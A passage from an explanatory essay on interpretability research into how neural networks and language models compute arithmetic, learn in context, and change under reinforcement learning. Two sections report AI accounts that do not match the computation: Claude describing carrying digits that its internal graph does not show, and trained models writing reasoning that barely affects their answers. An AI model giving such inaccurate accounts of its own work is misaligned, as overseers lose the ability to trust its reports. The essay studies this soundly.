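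Removing a frequency from the final scores comes close to editing the answer itself, so on its own it is weak evidence about the earlier steps. The researchers also intervened earlier, on the neurons' activity. The output weights read this activity mainly along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the activity along those ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. The researchers then replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

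This evidence rules out a plain table about as firmly as an experiment can. There is no reason a table would depend on five particular frequencies, and removing them would damage it only slightly. The analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task, and Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits for harder problems.

### A method that forms before the test scores improve

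Once the researchers knew which five frequencies mattered, they removed them from the network at each stage of training and measured how well it still did on its training pairs. A network that had memorised those pairs would do almost as well as before, while one that calculated the answers would do badly.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network fitted its training pairs without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary scores barely moved, and it was still right on the training pairs and wrong on most others. But removing the frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, because it was gradually replacing memory with calculation. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers finally faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

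The switch from memorising to the circular method depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circular method gives the same answers as memory with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it once both are present. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks kept memorising. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and accuracy on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

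This network would have failed a test on unseen pairs at pass 9,000, although most of the method was already there. For thousands of passes, its weights held both a store of answers and a method, and both contributed to the output, so whether the network had a method was a matter of degree.

Part of the procedure depends on the random starting weights, which nobody inspected, because they help determine which frequencies appear. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Before training, each neuron's weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows fastest, until it is the only one left. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency end up spread evenly around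 the circle, so their errors largely cancel, as in a majority vote.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks can also learn other methods for this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The standard one used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally. This network also placed the numbers on a circle, but then computed the answer differently.

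It took the point halfway between the two numbers. If we draw a line from the centre of the circle through that point, its direction depends only on the sum of the numbers, so all the pairs with the same sum lie along one line. The network then worked out which line the halfway point was nearest to. These lines divide the disc into thin slices, hence the name Pizza. The score at a frequency $k$ is

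$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the Pizza can score the same right answer differently for different pairs. Modulo 7, for example, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. At frequency 1, the Clock scores the right answer 1.00 in both cases, but the Pizza scores it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. The second score is low because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

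Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the second network. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, and it got 32.8% of all sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because pairs opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores on each circle, against 75% for the Clock formula. With all their circles in place, both this network and the Clock network got every sum right, so a test that counts correct answers could not distinguish them.

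The researchers then built intermediate networks by varying the attention rate, a setting that runs from 0 for fixed attention to 1 for ordinary attention. The Clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other parts of a transformer compute easily. As the researchers raised the attention rate, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate.

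Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for placing the numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The Clock and the Pizza are the best understood procedures for this task, but they may not be the most common.

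### One algorithm or several

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the Clock is a special case of an algorithm that works for every finite group. A group is a collection of operations in which any two combine to give an operation in the same collection. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another is again a rearrangement. The hours on a clock also form a group. The algorithm turns each operation into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how well it matches the product. When the matrices are rotations of a circle, this algorithm reduces to the Clock.

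Researchers tested the proposal on a network trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and discarding the rest lowered the loss by 70%. They concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm, although the choice of matrices varies between training runs.

Other researchers soon disputed this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, which used cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. The numbers 0 to 5, for instance, can be divided into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

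Chughtai and colleagues also had ablation evidence, so this dispute shows the limits of what such evidence can prove. Even when a description fits a network's scores, and the network still works after researchers remove everything the description leaves out, a different description can also fit. Kripke's problem therefore applies to mechanisms too, because any finite set of measurements fits more than one account of the steps. The problem is milder for mechanisms because two accounts usually predict different results for some further intervention, which researchers can carry out.

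McCracken and colleagues try to reconcile the findings. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The theorem does not apply directly to 113, which is prime, but they argue that networks do something similar approximately: each neuron responds to a range of candidates that lie close together on its circle, different frequencies pick out different ranges, and the right answer is the one that falls in all of them. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza implement the same strategy in different ways.

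The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By their formula, four frequencies picked at random give at least an even chance of separating the right answer modulo 113 from every wrong answer by more than 0.4. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $p$, and this held in the networks they trained. The argument assumes that each neuron responds to a single wave, which their experiments support for modular addition. For other groups, they present their claim as a conjecture to test.

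Whether a Pizza network has the same method as a Clock network depends on how much detail we include in a method, and Marr's distinction between what and how does not settle how much to include. Both networks use overlapping ranges on circles to find the sum. But to predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong, we would have to know which of the two it was, because only the Pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

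### How design choices shift the procedure

An engineer who trains a network also chooses a learning rule, the procedure for calculating each neuron's share of the error and using it to change the weights. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied this rule in networks trained on addition modulo 31. Under four of the rules, the networks fitted all their training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on unseen ones for 15,000 passes. Those networks had a store of answers but no method, although they were trained on the same task as the others.

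Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same circular method, but the number of neurons that carried it out varied. Under the most common rule, the method occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers made the learning signal the same size for every neuron, without changing its direction, the figure rose to 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs was nearly the same, at 99.8% and 97.6%.

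The spread-out version coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated version learned subtraction in 640 further passes, against 1,540 for the spread-out one and 1,410 for a network that started from nothing, largely because it had idle neurons to use. Two networks with the same method and similar scores can therefore differ in how well they withstand damage and how quickly they learn a new task.

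The researchers in these experiments set the attention rate, the width, the weight decay, the amount of data and the learning rule, but none of them wrote the procedure that the network ended up with. Their settings made one procedure more likely than another, or determined whether the network found a method at all. Now that Zhong and colleagues have mapped the boundary, an engineer who wants a Clock can raise the attention rate and probably get one, but would still have to examine the trained network's internals to be sure.

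## The methods found inside language models

The networks that learned to add on a clock face could do nothing else. A language model learns arithmetic while it learns to predict web pages, books and code, so researchers studying how it adds must first find the parts that do the adding. Their main tool is activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, record the activity of one part, and insert that activity into a run on another prompt. If inserting a part's activity from "21 + 17 =" makes the model more likely to answer "226 - 68 =" with 38, that part carries information the model uses to calculate.

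### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied this technique to four models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used only numbers that fit into a single token (up to 1,000 for Llama 3), so each model had to produce its whole answer at once. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the later layers then calculated the answer there. The parts the researchers identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for the calculation.

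Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules depended on whether a number was even, or on its remainder after division. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 - 68, suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types.

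They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because other rules also applied to them.

A bag of heuristics is more than a store of answers, because one rule applies to thousands of problems, including new ones. But the rules may not work equally well on all of them. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but they found that, on average, more rule-following neurons were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. This difference explains the errors only weakly, and the evidence comes from 50 correct and 50 incorrect problems.

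The researchers also compared copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training and found that the rules built up gradually, with no sudden switch from memory to calculation like the one in the clock-face networks. However, the earliest copy they studied could already do arithmetic well, so a different mechanism may have come before the rules.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how a model represents a number, then what its neurons do. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

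Inside these models, a number has a position along a line and a position on each of several circles. The researchers describe the model's internal state for a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos(2\pi a/T),\ \sin(2\pi a/T),\ \dots\big],$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a matrix $C$ fitted to the model. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, much like a spiral staircase. With $T = 10$, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another.

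Their proposal is that the models add by rotation, as the clock-face networks did, but on circles that suit decimal numbers. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. Like the extra frequencies on the clock face, the circles with shorter periods help by placing neighbouring numbers further apart. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, but only 3.6° apart on the one with period 100. The line separates 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

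Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the internal state for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The full state raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The fitted helix, which describes that state with nine terms, raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of terms raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The model therefore uses something very close to the helix when it adds. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the statistical summary did better than the helix, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that it uses for other tasks.

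The researchers also traced the order of events in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

The evidence for the rotation itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that step. When they replaced the inputs of the important neurons with fitted formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three models. They acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

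### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most neurons serve several unrelated purposes, so the researchers trained 30 million features to replace them. Features behave like neurons but are rarely active, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhymes with "it". For a given prompt, software then graphs which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

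When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph showed two paths. One added approximate values to get about 92. The other used only the last digits. It included a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and this feature favoured results ending in 5. The two paths combined late in the network to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

This procedure never carries a one, because the approximate path only has to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105. If its estimate were off by more than five, the answer would be wrong by ten. The feature for the last digits was also active in text without a plus sign, such as a citation whose year can be calculated from the journal's founding date and the volume number. So the model had not simply memorised the wording of a sum.

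The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in the original model. Their simplest test used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggests that Claude gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although the graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

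The technique has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they publish are successes. The graphs capture only part of the computation. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why it attended to one word and not another. Each graph covers only a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 does not establish that Claude adds every pair of two-digit numbers this way, and it provides no evidence about how Claude adds ten-digit numbers.

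### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. The main study in each group includes both GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so different weights cannot explain the disagreement about those two models.

Much of the difference between these findings comes from the level of description. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, as one of Claude's paths does. The line and the circle with period 100 give the approximate size, as the other path does. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are largely of the same two kinds, based on ranges and remainders. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle with period 10 will look like a rule about numbers ending in a particular digit when it is studied alone.

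*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence for this reading in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could in principle move six places round it. When the researchers inserted the activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they inserted activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, for reasons not fully clear.

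In layer 18 they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that do the adding for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. The neurons fall into separate groups, each calculating the sum's position on one circle. So in this model, the heuristics describe individual neurons and the helix describes their combined output.

Feucht and colleagues also found where some of the model's mistakes occurred. On questions it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum of 30 but failed to convert 30 into a month. This suggests that the model uses an addition procedure shared with other tasks, followed by a less reliable step that converts the sum into an answer. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving the sum to another position on the circles, but they had to multiply the strength of the signal by ten, so something else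 in the network probably also helps determine the result.

The model represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. Finding a structure inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model computes with it, so it matters that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix, a proposed representation of numbers, by patching the model's internal activations and measuring the effect on its output.

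Researchers still disagree about whether a single systematic procedure lies behind the neurons or only a set of overlapping rules. A single procedure should work for all numbers in its range, while overlapping rules will miss some cases. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy of 98% is compatible with either, because even a good procedure can make errors when the components that carry it out are noisy. The answer may also differ between models. *Addition in Four Movements* cites evidence of column sums and carrying in some Llama models with 7 billion parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models that read numbers one digit at a time need additional steps to combine the digits.

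The methods of networks that learn only addition are easier to determine. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out the algorithm of a small model trained on six-digit sums. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

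### Learning from examples in the prompt

People can also give a language model a task it has never met, by putting a few solved examples into the prompt. The weights stay fixed while it reads them, so whatever procedure extracts the pattern must have formed in training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they understand it best for linear regression, where the task is to predict a number $y$ from a list of numbers $x$ by means of hidden coefficients $w$:

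$$y = w \cdot x.$$

Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on prompts made of such pairs, with 20 new random coefficients for every prompt. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error fell almost exactly as fast as that of least squares, the standard statistical method, which picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2.$$

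Memorization could not explain this result. The transformer was trained on about 32 million sets of coefficients, and using even the closest set to solve a new problem would have produced a far larger error than the transformer did.

Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), explained how attention could do it. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, can also fit the coefficients. Starting from zero, one step of size $\eta$ sets $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

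$$\eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This step compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by how well the inputs match, as attention does. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new input is 4, the weights are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the sum is 3 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 60. Multiplying by a step size of $\eta = 0.2$ gives a prediction of 12, which is right because each $y$ is three times its $x$. Von Oswald and colleagues first wrote down weights that make a simplified attention layer carry out this step. They then trained such a layer from random weights, and it made practically the same predictions.

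Akyürek and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, found that shallow transformers behaved more like a step of gradient descent and deeper ones more like least squares. The researchers could also read approximate values of the hidden coefficients from the network's internal activity, which is better evidence of a procedure than matching predictions.

These transformers were trained only on regression problems. It is less clear how models trained on text learn from examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They argued that these heads account for much of in-context learning, but their evidence for larger models was mainly correlational. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023),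 in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and found that they affected its predictions differently. For instance, the order of the examples matters in a prompt but has no effect on gradient descent over the whole set. Large models clearly learn from examples, but nobody has shown that they use the algorithm found in the small ones.

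### A stated method that differs from the actual one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens, but their graph for the sum shows none of these steps.

Claude's explanation probably differs from its calculation because the two abilities came from different parts of the training data. Many texts explain addition, and nearly all of them describe carrying, so a model that predicts explanations well will describe carrying too. When the model predicts a sum, the loss depends only on the answer, and ordinary training never compares the explanation with the calculation. Claude's reply was therefore a good account of how people add, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a report of what happened inside the network. The graph is incomplete, so a carry could occur in the parts it misses, but the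 two paths are enough to produce the answer without one. These findings don't settle whether a system must be able to describe a method for the method to be its own.

### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, so the steps can influence the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the steps do influence it after reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

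Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. If the full reasoning has $T$ tokens,

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are and equals zero when they are the same. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first word to the last, CIR is zero and the reasoning changed nothing. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the final line, CIR is high.

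The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning gives a reader enough to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, because reasoning can pass it with some steps missing.

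Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In geometry, the trained model tended to write down slopes and intersection points and then use them. When it had to rotate and crop grids of numbers, its reasoning often shrank to a vague plan, even though its answers had improved.

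A low CIR could also occur if a model settles the answer in its first few lines and spends the rest checking it, because averaging over all the cut-off points would hide the importance of those early lines. But the researchers also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote out reasoning, with an average difference of about 5 points. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out reasoning scored 18 points higher. So on the first group of tasks, the model had most likely learned to find the answer internally, without relying on the reasoning it wrote.

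These models are small, and the result may not hold for large ones on problems too hard to solve without intermediate steps. The fault is also fairly easy to correct. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. CIR then rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, whereas it ended near 0.05 without those examples. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, with little or no loss of accuracy.

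### Telling a model's strategies apart

A model can also have several methods for one kind of problem. It may add 348 and 274 from the right, carrying digits, or add 300 and 200, then 40 and 70, then 8 and 4. Sampling many answers will produce a mixture from both methods, without labels showing which method produced each answer.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, try to separate such mixtures. They rewrite the model's distribution over responses $y$ to a question $x$ as

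$$p(y \mid x) \approx \int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz.$$

The router $r$ picks a value of $z$, which should stand for a strategy, and the generator $g$ writes a response that follows it. The original model already predicts the responses well without $z$, so ordinary training leaves $z$ unused. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore give extra weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, because the choice of strategy tends to show there. Once a solution has begun with "300", for example, most of what follows is predictable. When they emphasised the easy tokens instead, the separation got worse.

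They tested the technique on six kinds of problem, including addition, sorting and linear equations, each with three known strategies. They took a value of $z$ from one problem, reused it on another of the same kind, and checked whether the model followed the same strategy. With the extra weighting, the model largely did, although the training never used the strategy labels. The same region of $z$ could stand for unrelated strategies in different kinds of problem.

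Altabaa and Lafferty had first trained their base models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on an even mixture of the listed strategies. They therefore recovered strategies that people had put into the models, and it remains open whether the technique could find an unlisted one in free-form reasoning. The technique also defines a strategy by its written steps, so it would classify a solution that describes carrying the one as carrying, even if the network had reached the sum by combining an estimate with a last digit.

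## Whether reinforcement learning adds methods or brings out existing ones

If a language model acquires a method that nobody supplied, it may well do so during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the model writes its own solutions. This training usually makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what the models learn from it.

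One position is that RLVR makes the base model produce correct solutions more often when it could already produce them sometimes. The other is that RLVR builds procedures the base model could not practically produce, even with many more attempts than the trained model needs. Testing either claim requires giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

### How rare differs from absent

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts would give a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate pass@k for that problem as

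$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt is wrong. Suppose a model gets 2 of 8 attempts at a problem right. There are 70 ways to choose 4 of the 8 attempts, and 15 of those groups include neither correct attempt, so pass@4 is 1 - 15/70, or 79%. The model's score is the average pass@$k$ over all problems.

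If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected pass@k is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.001$, pass@16 is 1.6% and pass@1024 is 64%. A researcher who sampled 16 attempts would probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, while one who sampled 1,024 would probably see it succeed. If $p$ were zero, pass@k would be zero for every $k$. But a measured score of zero does not prove that $p$ is zero, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts has a pass@1024 of only 0.1%.

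A language model gives almost every solution a probability above zero, because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token some probability. With enough attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would write any proof. The claim that a solution is "already in the base model" is therefore trivial unless it specifies a limit on the number of attempts. Most of the studies below set this limit between 128 and 1,024.

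### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

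A base model can solve more problems over many attempts than its trained version, despite having lower average accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that training can make success rates on different problems diverge. Suppose a base model succeeds 5% of the time on each of two problems, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

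A model that makes hundreds of attempts may also reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. For the trained model, this was true of 23 out of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

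The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. To find out whether the base model would have written the same solutions, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity,

$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gave to the $t$-th of the solution's $T$ tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly between two tokens. The base model gave the trained model's solutions a low perplexity, similar to that of its own most typical answers.

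This last test is too weak to show that all the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. It used two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model is unlikely to produce. For example, if the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 each and the other ten a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the base model would produce all ten of those tokens only once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

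The evidence from solved problems is much better, although the result depends on the training method. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could change this. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the trained model's pass@k above the base model's across the range of k.

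### Only sampled answers earn rewards

A theoretical argument supports the same position. RLVR rewards answers that the model produces, so it can't reinforce a solution that never appears. In the common scheme that compares each attempt with the average of its group, if all eight attempts in a group are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt.

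The argument holds for a single update on a single problem, but a long training run isn't necessarily limited to repeating what the base model did. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a reward on an easy problem also changes its answers to hard ones. After each update, the model samples from its new weights, which may make a previously rare solution common enough to earn a reward. At first, the model may be unable to find a solution that needs three unusual steps, but if each step also helps with an easier problem, training can make all three common before the model combines them.

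### Learning when to use a skill

The studies above compare how many problems models solve. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make a base model reason like its trained counterpart without changing its weights. They grouped the sentences in a trained model's reasoning by the network activity behind them, which gave 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier point. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its internal activity.

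The base model then solved problems with steering. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which steering vector to apply. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering at 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the gain in accuracy on average. The largest base model's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on school word problems, compared with 97.2% for its trained counterpart. On harder problems it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8%.

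When the researchers chose the kind of step at random in two of the models, the share of the gain recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. For distilled models, the whole procedure recovered only 11% of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches new skills. They acknowledge that their steering vectors may have suited the distilled models less well.

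The researchers fitted the steering vectors to the trained model's choice of tokens, so the vectors were not independent of that model. Still, 15 vectors can't hold the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must supply most of the ability to solve them. It is harder to say what learning "when" to use a skill includes, because it can amount to learning a method. A child who can already add single digits and write a one at the top of a column learns column addition by learning when to do each.

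### A few decisions, or a few hundred

Zhang, Lu and colleagues narrowed the difference further in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. Training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers let the base model write each solution, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.44%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

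They also forced the base model to start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did. This alone raised accuracy to 13.23%, achieving 35% of the gain from training. The increase exceeds the spread of about two points between repeated runs of the base model. One ordinary word cannot contain a method for competition mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the extra problems, and the word elicited that ability.

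The remaining gain is harder to classify. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.48%. After the same opening, using the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.74%, compared with 18.44% using the trained model's tokens. So the trained model's choice of words mattered, as well as where those words were used.

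The paper's subtitle refers to "a few decisions the base model would not make", but 4% of a long solution is a lot of tokens. In the 38 successful solutions that the researchers examined in detail, the trained model made 9,099 changes, or about 240 per solution. Nearly three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and many probably made no difference. But each insertion changes the text that the base model continues, and the mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

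The base and trained models had nearly equal pass@256 scores, 61.64% and 61.40%, so here the base model caught up with the trained one without clearly overtaking it. The mixture of the two reached 67.50%. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. The choices a model learns in training can therefore help with more problems than its own pass@k suggests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this does not show that reinforcement learning creates solutions unavailable to the base model.

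### Small gains multiply over many steps

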